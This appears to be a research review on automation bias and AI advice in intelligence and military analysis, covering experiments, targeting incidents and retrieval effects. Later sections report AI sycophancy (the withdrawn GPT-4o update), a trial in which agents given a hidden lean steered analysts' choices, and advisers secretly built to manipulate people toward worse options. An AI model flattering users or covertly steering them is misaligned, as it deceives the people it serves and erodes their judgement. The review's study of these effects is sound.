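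This miss rate determines how much a morning without alerts should reassure the analyst. Suppose an attack would produce one important report overnight and an exercise would produce none. If the system finds 95% of important reports, not getting a genuine alert divides the odds of an attack by 20. If it finds only 30%, not getting one divides them by about 1.4. The high threshold that makes alerts accurate also makes the system miss more reports, so an analyst who has seen mostly correct alerts for months and doesn't know the miss rate will probably be too reassured when none arrive.

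*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments. In one of them, by Matzen and colleagues, people found it harder to notice when an AI had missed a target than when it had raised a false alarm.

An analyst can miss an unflagged item for reasons other than trusting the machine too much. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" obscures several causes, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address them all. An analyst who spends the whole morning on twelve flagged items may know that the system misses things but have no time to look for them. If nothing outside the notice had hinted at medical activity, the fault would lie with the ranking, not with the analyst's judgement.

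### When the machine agrees and when it differs

Accepting a machine's answer is often sensible. Suppose an analyst is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, the system is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right about 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, against 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07). An analyst who changes their mind for this reason and turns out to be wrong was unlucky rather than biased. When they agree, their shared answer is right about 95% of the time.

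But the 95% depends on the analyst's and the system's mistakes being unrelated. A system that has learned from this analyst's clicks may just be returning the analyst's own view. In that case, their agreement leaves the chance that the judgement is right at 70%, though the analyst would still feel that a second expert had confirmed it.

Other reactions to a machine can look like automation bias or hide it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The analyst in this table expects an exercise.

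| | The system also concludes "exercise" | The system concludes "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | The analyst accepts the answer because the system has a good record on such questions and nothing contradicts it | The analyst changes their mind because the system's record is better than their own |
| Automation bias | The analyst accepts the answer and ignores a cable that contradicts it | The analyst drops a well-founded view without opening the reports that support it |
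| Confirmation bias | The analyst accepts the answer because it fits | The analyst rejects the answer because it doesn't fit |
| Algorithm aversion | The analyst gives the answer no weight, though the same answer from an equally reliable colleague would have counted | The analyst rejects the answer, but would have accepted it from an equally reliable colleague |

When the system agrees with the analyst, justified trust, automation bias and confirmation bias all lead the analyst to accept the answer. These causes are easier to tell apart when the system disagrees, so most experiments create disagreement. But an analyst who is shown only confirming results will mostly see agreement, which researchers have studied less.

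Some apparent automation bias may really be confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people used an algorithm's scores to decide whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than on a similar score for a Dutch teacher. Two other studies in the review also found confirmation bias and no automation bias. An analyst who behaves this way would examine the attack alert closely and accept the exercise alert at a glance.

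### Early experiments in simulated cockpits

The classic experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the computer. Those who relied on the instruments alone did better than those who had the computer.

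Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran experiments with professional pilots of computerised aircraft, who might be harder to mislead than students in a basic simulator. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An analyst with a similar false memory could tell an editor in good faith that the satellite pictures had supported an alert.

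Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong directions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, which matter more for tailored notices.

These experiments remain useful as history, but the aids in them monitored a few known systems. An intelligence system might summarise thousands of documents on a question for which analysts have no equivalent of a gauge to check the summary against.

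### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

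Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which mistakes in this kind of decision killed three people. Failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to the deaths, as did a habit of relying on its automated settings.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds against the clock, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change the answer. The experimenters varied three features of the advice at random:

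- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it.
- It was correct or incorrect.

In a ninth condition, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as fully tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a fully tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they did so more often for an AI than for a human. Perhaps they assumed that an AI still in testing would perform better than an analyst at the same stage.

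Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much people already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level would change their answers after AI advice.

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling, at the peak | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People with no background in AI distrust it, people with a little background trust it too much, and people with a lot are better judges of when to use it.

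The curve is plausible, but the evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the sample size suggests. The differences are modest, and few people were at the top end, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Switching also includes changing a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not the same as automation bias.

A more basic difficulty is that most participants could hardly do the task, even without time pressure. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to switch when a program described as well tested disagrees. The program was wrong about half the time, but participants had no way of knowing that. Some of what looks like automation bias here is therefore reasonable trust in what the experimenters told them. Competence does matter,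 though. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets training to become army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

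The study used only the easier rounds to measure automation bias, because in those rounds participants could check the aircraft against a guide and see that the AI was wrong.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice from a fully tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
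| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. That difference is too large to be a likely result of chance, though the cadets' figure rests on only 20 cases. Cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had finished testing, which the civilians in this sample mostly ignored, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. (The article's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, but the direction is the same.)

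The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses, but they were less impressed by its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were the larger group by 7 points.

Kahn and colleagues think military training probably contributed to the difference between cadets and civilians, but say they can't prove it. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were better at the task from the start, and more of them were men and had studied science or engineering. They were also all in the United States and took the survey in 2025, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets still did better after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust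 in AI and background in AI, which makes simple explanations less likely. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed all of the cadets' initial advantage.

Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison. If training did help, it may have done so by building general habits, such as sticking to a checklist under pressure, rather than by teaching people more about AI.

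Kahn and colleagues also conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and that cadets were no better than civilians at avoiding it. They count every failure to switch to the AI's correct answer as aversion. With five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would have had about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. If so, the 44% greatly overstates aversion. The same problem does not explain why cadets made fewer errors of commission, because people who start with more correct answers have more chances to be talked out of them.

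Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

The experiment also did not test errors of omission, because the adviser, when present, always gave an answer. The cadets' good results are therefore evidence about how they would treat a wrong alert, but not about whether they would look for information the system had failed to flag.

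### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

Much of an analyst's checking is duller than identifying enemy aircraft, such as confirming that a program has copied the right number from a table of railway shipments. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States a similar task using companies' greenhouse gas reports. The workers saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

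Half the workers saw three correct figures first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they treated the remaining seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference either. Requiring people to type in the right value after marking a figure as wrong led them to make fewer corrections and accept more errors. But it also stopped them changing figures that were already right, so overall accuracy did not fall. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between workers, accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement (68% compared with 66%).

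People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. The version of *Bias in the Loop* in the *Harvard Data Science Review* describes attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance. However, only 1,230 of the workers had taken the survey that measured attitudes, and the experiment was unusually favourable to sceptics because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. Rejecting every figure without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all. Sceptics also rejected correct figures by mistake more often. With a system that was right 95% of the time, they would have fewer errors to catch and many more correct figures to reject by mistake.

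How often people caught an error depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the reporting rules to see the problem, they caught only 31%. An analyst would probably notice that a summary had turned 40 tanks into 400, but would find it much harder to notice that the program had counted reservists on their annual training as part of a mobilisation.

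The experiment by Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it shows which errors people miss but not how many of those errors the AI caused.

### How far the results apply to working analysts

The best evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine, which accounts for 11 of the 35 experiments in the 2025 review, compared with five for national security. In one of the medical experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience reduced errors of commission but did not eliminate them, and errors of omission were similar at every level of experience.

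The radiologists' result is more relevant to analysts than the aircraft results are, because radiologists also interpret ambiguous pictures for a living. Expert analysts will probably follow some wrong outputs too. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because an intelligence desk differs from a laboratory in several ways, some of which would increase the effect and others reduce it.

Having more time probably makes analysts less likely to defer to the machine. Romeo and Conti describe experiments in which people followed the AI's suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide, and few analysts have to answer in seven seconds. Editors also challenge analysts' drafts, but the two-person crews show that colleagues don't always catch mistakes.

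Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and Conti found that people trust automation more than they should when its work is hard to verify or when it is usually accurate. A participant in the aircraft experiment could verify the advice by comparing a wing's shape with a guide, but an analyst might have to read several hundred transcripts to verify a summary of State A's radio traffic. Some judgements about State A's intentions may be impossible to verify until the brigades cross the border or go home.

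Participants in the aircraft experiments also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a tailored notice usually reaches analysts before they have formed a view. Agudo and colleagues, whose experiment is also in the review, found that people were significantly more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own. In a medical comparison by Cabitza and colleagues, showing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but made its mistakes more influential. The aircraft experiments may therefore understate how strongly a wrong notice would affect someone who has not yet formed a view. An analyst who has covered State A for ten years is more likely to have one already.

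All of this makes automation bias among analysts likely, but there is no good estimate of how common it is. An agency could produce one by placing known errors and omissions in a realistic set of reports and comparing analysts who have the system with those who don't.

### Analysts who distrust AI

Many analysts may trust AI too little rather than too much. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph for the US government's National Intelligence University, describes a "troubled relationship" between analysts and AI. Hood, who worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, spoke to analysts and managers across the US intelligence agencies. Some enjoyed working with AI systems, while others avoided them whenever possible. These conversations are good evidence that distrust exists, but the monograph does not count how many people felt each way, so it is poor evidence of how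 widespread the distrust is.

Earlier research gives some reasons for it. Hood describes experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst in which people who saw both a human and an algorithm make mistakes later preferred the human's advice, even though the algorithm did better overall. In another study, people thought less of a doctor who consulted a computerised aid than of one who consulted a human expert. Analysts have to defend their drafts to colleagues, so they may similarly worry that colleagues will think less of them for citing a program. But people sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's, especially for questions that seem objective.

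Hood also ran experiments with intelligence staff, which are rare in public research. In one, imagery analysts counted four-door saloon cars in blurry satellite pictures. Of the 75 who began, 47 finished. All received a count from a supposed AI. Some saw only the count, and others saw a dense table of statistics for six models and had to work out which model to prefer. Those with the table were off by 3.9 cars on average, compared with 6.1 for those with the count alone.

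The analysts who saw only the count said they relied on the AI somewhat more, but their answers were no closer to its recommendations. Asking analysts whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out how much they use it. The review describes the opposite mismatch in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, where radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway.

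In Hood's second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors looked for errors in a text. Half could choose between the simple and the detailed format, and 89% of them finished the task, compared with 45% of those who had no choice. When people chose the simple format, their accuracy also improved to match that of people with the detailed one. The difference in completion rates suggests that some of the distrust is a reaction to how agencies introduce AI rather than to AI itself, although dropping out of an unpopular experiment is not the same as refusing to use a tool at work.

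These results don't establish that analysts reject good advice, because the AI's individual counts were often wrong. Hood generated them at random around the right answer, so they were correct only on average. Analysts had little reason to follow an individual count, so those who ignored the counts were not showing algorithm aversion. The monograph is also inconsistent about whether detailed explanations made people dislike the AI more or less.

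Distrust and automation bias can exist in the same office, or even in the same person. An analyst may argue with every conclusion a system offers but never wonder what it left out of the morning notice. This kind of distrust would reduce errors of commission but not errors of omission.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces extensively used the Maven Smart System, the American counterpart of NATO's system, to speed up targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

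The cause is much less certain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

Even if the press reports are right, the failure could have been one of several kinds. If an old record listed the building as a military site and the staff had nothing newer, accepting the record was a mistake about the data, and calling it automation bias would add little. If someone had a warning or a recent picture showing a school and disregarded it because the system listed the building as a target, that would be an error of commission. The staff may also have been following orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures require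 people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them rather than with an individual's bias.

The speed of the campaign makes weak checking plausible. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though with many teams working at once, each had longer than that per target. To decide between the explanations, an investigator would need to know what the system displayed, which warnings existed, and who saw them before the strike.

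### Unit 8200 before and after October 2023

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking Israeli intelligence by surprise. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, announced his resignation in September 2024 and accepted responsibility for his part in the failure. Whether reliance on technology contributed to the failure is disputed.

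The New York Times (2023), in *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago*, reported that Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas training exercise closely resembled the plan, and a colonel dismissed the warning. This case is very close to the State A question, but it looks more like confirmation bias than automation bias. In this account, a person gave the right warning and another person rejected it, apparently because it conflicted with a common belief that Hamas would not attempt an attack on that scale.

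Former officers made a broader complaint in *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (The Washington Post, 2024). They said the unit had put too much emphasis on technology and had made it harder for analysts to get warnings to senior commanders. If so, technology could have contributed to the surprise even if no one wrongly trusted a particular output, because the analysts who might have corrected its errors would have had less influence. These are individuals' opinions, formed in hindsight after a disaster, and they don't show how the unit would have performed with less technology.

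After the attack, debate shifted to targeting in Gaza, where the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early press reports said the people checking its recommendations had only seconds for each one. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post's reporting, think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the number of people wrongly identified depended largely on a threshold commanders chose, and more careful checking by junior staff might have changed little.

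## Assistants and agents that answer the analyst's questions

A one-sided question to an assistant can leave an analyst with evidence for only one view, even if the system has no profile of the analyst to learn from. This can happen when every sentence of the answer is true and the analyst has checked each one against its source.

### How the wording shapes the answer

Suppose the State A analyst asks an assistant to "find evidence that State A is preparing to attack", and a colleague asks it, "What are State A's brigades near the border doing?" The assistant turns each request into a database search and passes only the few passages that match best to a language model, which writes the answer.

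The two answers start to differ at the search step. The assistant might turn the analyst's request into searches for "attack preparations" and "invasion plan", and the colleague's request into searches for "brigade movements", "supplies" and "orders". Many systems also measure the cosine similarity between the question and each passage, so the question takes the place of a recommender's profile of the analyst.

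In a simplified example, each list has only three entries: talk of an attack, talk of an exercise, and movements or supplies. (Real systems use hundreds or thousands of entries, most without a simple meaning.) The analyst's question might score 3, 0 and 1, and the colleague's 1, 1 and 3.

| Passage | Its scores | Match with "find evidence that State A is preparing to attack" | Match with "What are State A's brigades near the border doing?" |
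|---|---|---|---|
| An informant says the brigades are about to attack | 4, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A newspaper column predicts an attack | 4, 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| The defence ministry denies planning an attack and calls the movement an exercise | 3, 3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Stocks of blood arrive at the border | 0, 0, 4 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Orders give a date for returning to barracks after the exercise | 0, 3, 2 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

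If the assistant keeps the three best matches, the analyst gets the informant, the column and the denial, while the colleague gets the blood stocks, the return date and the informant. The analyst's wording has excluded the return date, which is the best evidence for an exercise, and the blood report, which supports the attack hypothesis without using any of its vocabulary. A better search model might connect blood with war and find that report, but it would probably still miss the return date, because the analyst didn't ask about anything like it.

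The model then has to fit three passages into a short reply. It might write that an informant expects an attack and a newspaper columnist agrees. The ministry's denial isn't evidence of an attack, so the model can leave it out and still do what the analyst asked. The model may also drop the detail that the informant heard the news from a cousin in another unit. The colleague's answer can be incomplete too, because blood stocks and a return date support opposite conclusions, and the model may leave out whichever doesn't fit a coherent summary.

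### What a successful search is worth

Klayman and Ha's defence of looking for expected evidence works only if the search can fail to find it. A search of a large database will almost always find some, and an assistant that always returns its three best passages never reports that it found none.

Suppose 2,000 items came in this week. Each has a 0.2% chance of looking like evidence of an attack if an exercise is under way, and a 0.4% chance if a real attack is coming. An item that looks like such evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2 if it was drawn at random, so an analyst who treats three of them as a fair sample will multiply the odds of an attack by 8. But there would be about four such items during an exercise and about eight before an attack, so the assistant can probably find three in either case.

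| What the analyst learns | Chance before an attack | Chance during an exercise | Effect on the odds of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three such items exist | 99% | 76% | Multiply by 1.3 |
| Exactly four exist | 6% | 20% | Divide by 3.4 |
| Exactly eight exist | 14% | 3% | Multiply by 4.7 |

The total is far more informative than the three examples. Four alarming reports in the whole week would make an exercise more likely, because an attack should have produced more. A typical answer gives the examples without the total, and few analysts would know the normal rates.

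### Experiments with one-sided searches

People's beliefs influence the search terms they type, and searching this way affects what they go on believing. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied this with topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. The research included 21 experiments with nearly 10,000 participants, according to PsyPost's *Scientists show how you’re unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*. Search tools built to return the most relevant results gave people material that supported their existing beliefs, even when they weren't trying to confirm anything.

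In two of the experiments, prompting users to correct for their own narrow searches had only a limited effect. In two others, Leung and Urminsky built their own search engine and chatbot and broadened the results, and people became more willing to change their minds. This suggests the narrow results, and not just stubbornness, had kept people from changing their beliefs.

Language models may encourage one-sided questions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early comparison, found that people asked more of them when they searched by conversing with a language model than when they used conventional web search. A model that shared the user's opinion made the imbalance worse. The models in that experiment are now long out of date, but part of the effect came from the people, who have more room to express an opinion in a full sentence than in two keywords.

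Analysts may do better than the public because of their professional standards, but they can still pick up a loaded question from someone else. If a minister asks "Is State A about to attack?", it is natural for the analyst to type nearly the same question.

### When a model agrees with its user

Besides doing what the analyst asks, a model can shift its own judgement towards the analyst's, which researchers call sycophancy. If the analyst writes "I'm fairly sure this is an exercise. Do the reports bear that out?", a sycophantic model will treat the same passages as stronger evidence of an exercise than it would if the analyst hadn't given an opinion.

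One cause is training on people's ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said an added training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A recommender that learns from clicks has the same weakness, except that here everyone's ratings shape one model.

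However, agents don't always shift their results to match a belief they are given. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test of two AI coding agents on data about whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Many teams of human researchers had already analysed these data. Their results differed because of choices such as which countries and survey years to include, and their attitudes to immigration were a major reason for the differences. When the agents' instructions included an anti-immigration belief, each agent's average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some of their analytical choices, but not in the same pattern as the researchers who held that belief.

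This is encouraging for an analyst who states a view once and then asks the assistant to do a well-defined calculation. It is weaker evidence about a long conversation on State A's intentions, where no calculation constrains the answer and the analyst may object several times to an answer that doesn't fit their view.

### A trial with a secretly assigned lean

An assistant's own leanings can matter even if it never flatters anyone. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far experts follow an assistant's leanings. Anthropic ran the trial with its own coding agent, Claude Code. Fifty professional analysts used it to study data from an invented farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or close it. The service would be worth keeping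 if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity.

Each analyst had to make four analytical choices and then a recommendation. Each decision had two defensible options, and each analytical choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. For every analyst and every decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions required the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding unwelcome results, but allowed it to back down if the data clearly contradicted that case. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

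*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the paired options. The rates for each decision come from a Chinese press account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
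| How to compare farms | By how much each group changed over time, or by their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service, or the whole membership | 81% |

Overall, the analysts chose the option their agent leant towards 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, about 50% of choices would still have matched by coincidence. Comparing analysts whose agents leant opposite ways removes those coincidences and gives an effect of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This is consistent with the 86% figure, because if the agent's lean determined 72% of choices, half of the remaining 28% would match it by chance.

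In most cases the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many of the analysts probably had no view yet. But in the 38 cases where an analyst had already stated a preference, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before asking the agent to carry it out. The agent proposed changing two of the choices in the plan, and the analyst accepted.

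The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Analysts recommended extending the service 54% of the time when the agent favoured that and 36% when it favoured closure. The planned analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent's lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about 7% of such trials, so the result misses the usual 5% standard. The lean also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result misses the standard too (p = 0.110).

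Those figures cover only the agent's direct influence on the recommendation. By then the estimate was already above or below the board's threshold, partly because of the earlier choices. In an analysis outside the registered plan, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

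### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four analytical choices were about as confident as the others (71 out of 100, compared with 73).

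The 15% doesn't show that the other analysts were hiding anything or had forgotten. People asked why they chose a method will tend to give reasons, and a good reason is still good if it came from an agent. Some analysts may have been persuaded, and others may have gone along to save time. Either way, an editor can't tell from the written reasons that the analyst never weighed the other option.

Experts gave unreliable accounts of what influenced them long before language models existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the valuations of agents with years of experience as much as those of students. The students admitted this, but most of the professionals attributed their valuations to the property's features and their own judgement.

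### Limits of the trial and the error rates

The agent in the trial was instructed to argue for one side, so the 86% may be higher than it would be with an ordinary assistant. KIberblick's German account, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), describes other limitations. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

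An analyst who has specialised in State A for ten years would have firmer views than someone encountering a farming cooperative for the first time. But *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the AI's influence did not reliably fall with experience, self-rated skill, education or trust in AI. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

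The agent also seems to have been useful. Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, and graders assessed all the work without knowing which analysts had used AI. They found serious errors of method or code in 6 of the 11 analyses done without AI (55%) and 3 of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap in errors. But only the agent's leans were random, and the 11 chose to work without AI. People who decline such a tool may differ from those who use it in skill, patience or familiarity with current software, so the comparison can't show how many errors the agent prevented.

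Another study from the same month found a contrasting result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud as they worked through a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they got less done. Both results could be right, because the earlier study compares people with and without an agent, while Iqbal compares people who rely on one to different degrees.

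### When no answer is wrong

In most automation bias experiments, the machine is sometimes wrong and a careful person could discover the mistake. The analysts in the trial were choosing between two defensible options, so accepting the agent's suggestion was not an error and may have been a sensible use of an hour.

The State A analyst faces such choices constantly. Suppose satellites have counted 900 vehicles near the border. The nine earlier exercises averaged 600 vehicles, but the exercises have been growing, and the last three averaged 850. The present movement is 50% larger than the average for all nine but only 6% larger than the average for the last three. An agent that uses the nine-exercise average will produce a more alarming draft than one that uses the more recent average, even if both have the same data and neither makes a mistake.

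An editor who checks the draft for errors will find nothing to correct, a point KIberblick makes about reviews in general. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered. In 39% of decisions in the trial, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

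The trial's agent made its choice by coin flip, so it was as likely to contradict an analyst's view as to support it. But once an analyst had accepted that choice, the agent's arguments all supported a view the analyst now held, which shows that an agent can confirm an opinion it created.

Analysts also cannot rely on sensing that something is off. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people took advice on financial or emotional decisions. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's trial, some of the advisers secretly aimed to steer people towards a worse option, such as a product that locked them into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 98% of participants called the neutral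 adviser helpful, compared with 87% and 79% for the two kinds of misaligned adviser. The lower ratings suggest that people noticed a little, but most did not notice enough to object.

### Many analysts, one model

The coin flips in the trial gave different analysts different leans, so the effects of those leans would roughly cancel out across a large group. An ordinary model's preferences don't vary in this way from analyst to analyst. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

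Two analysts' reports could agree far more often if their agents share a model, even if neither analyst copies the other or learns anything extra about the cooperative. As a rough calculation, suppose each analyst follows their agent's lean 86% of the time, independently of the other. If both agents have the same leans, the analysts will agree on any one choice 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four choices 33% of the time. If separate coin flips set each agent's leans, the analysts will agree on any one choice 50% of the time and on all four 6% of the time.

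IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of a false consensus if many teams use one model. The minister's third country might ask two allied services about State A and be reassured by their agreement, without knowing that the same model had chosen the same baseline for both. The CIA's plan to put AI coworkers into all its analytic platforms makes this a practical concern, though the agency has not said how many different models it will use.

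Shared choices also have advantages. Two reports that define a troop build-up the same way are easier to compare, and the model's usual choice may be better than a tired analyst's. In the immigration study, a shared model would also have removed the influence of researchers' personal attitudes. But when human teams reach different answers from the same data, readers can see that the answer depends on the method, and they would lose that warning if the analyses were nearly identical.

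### Leaders who ask an assistant themselves

A minister with an AI assistant may not wait for the analyst. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, an opinion article for Time, Yarhi-Milo (2026) argues that AI could amplify leaders' own biases, returning their assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Yarhi-Milo is a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their opponents' intentions.

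This argument describes a risk and is not evidence that any leader has been misled. The experiments on narrow searches make the risk plausible, because a minister who already expects an attack will probably ask about one. A minister also has less time than an analyst to read the sources and may have no editor to ask why the answer omits the return date in the brigades' orders.

The agents in the October trial often changed the minds of people who had already taken a position. This suggests a different risk, that a leader might adopt a model's assumptions instead of having their own repeated back to them. Which happens presumably depends on whether the view in the model's answer comes from the leader's question or from the model itself.

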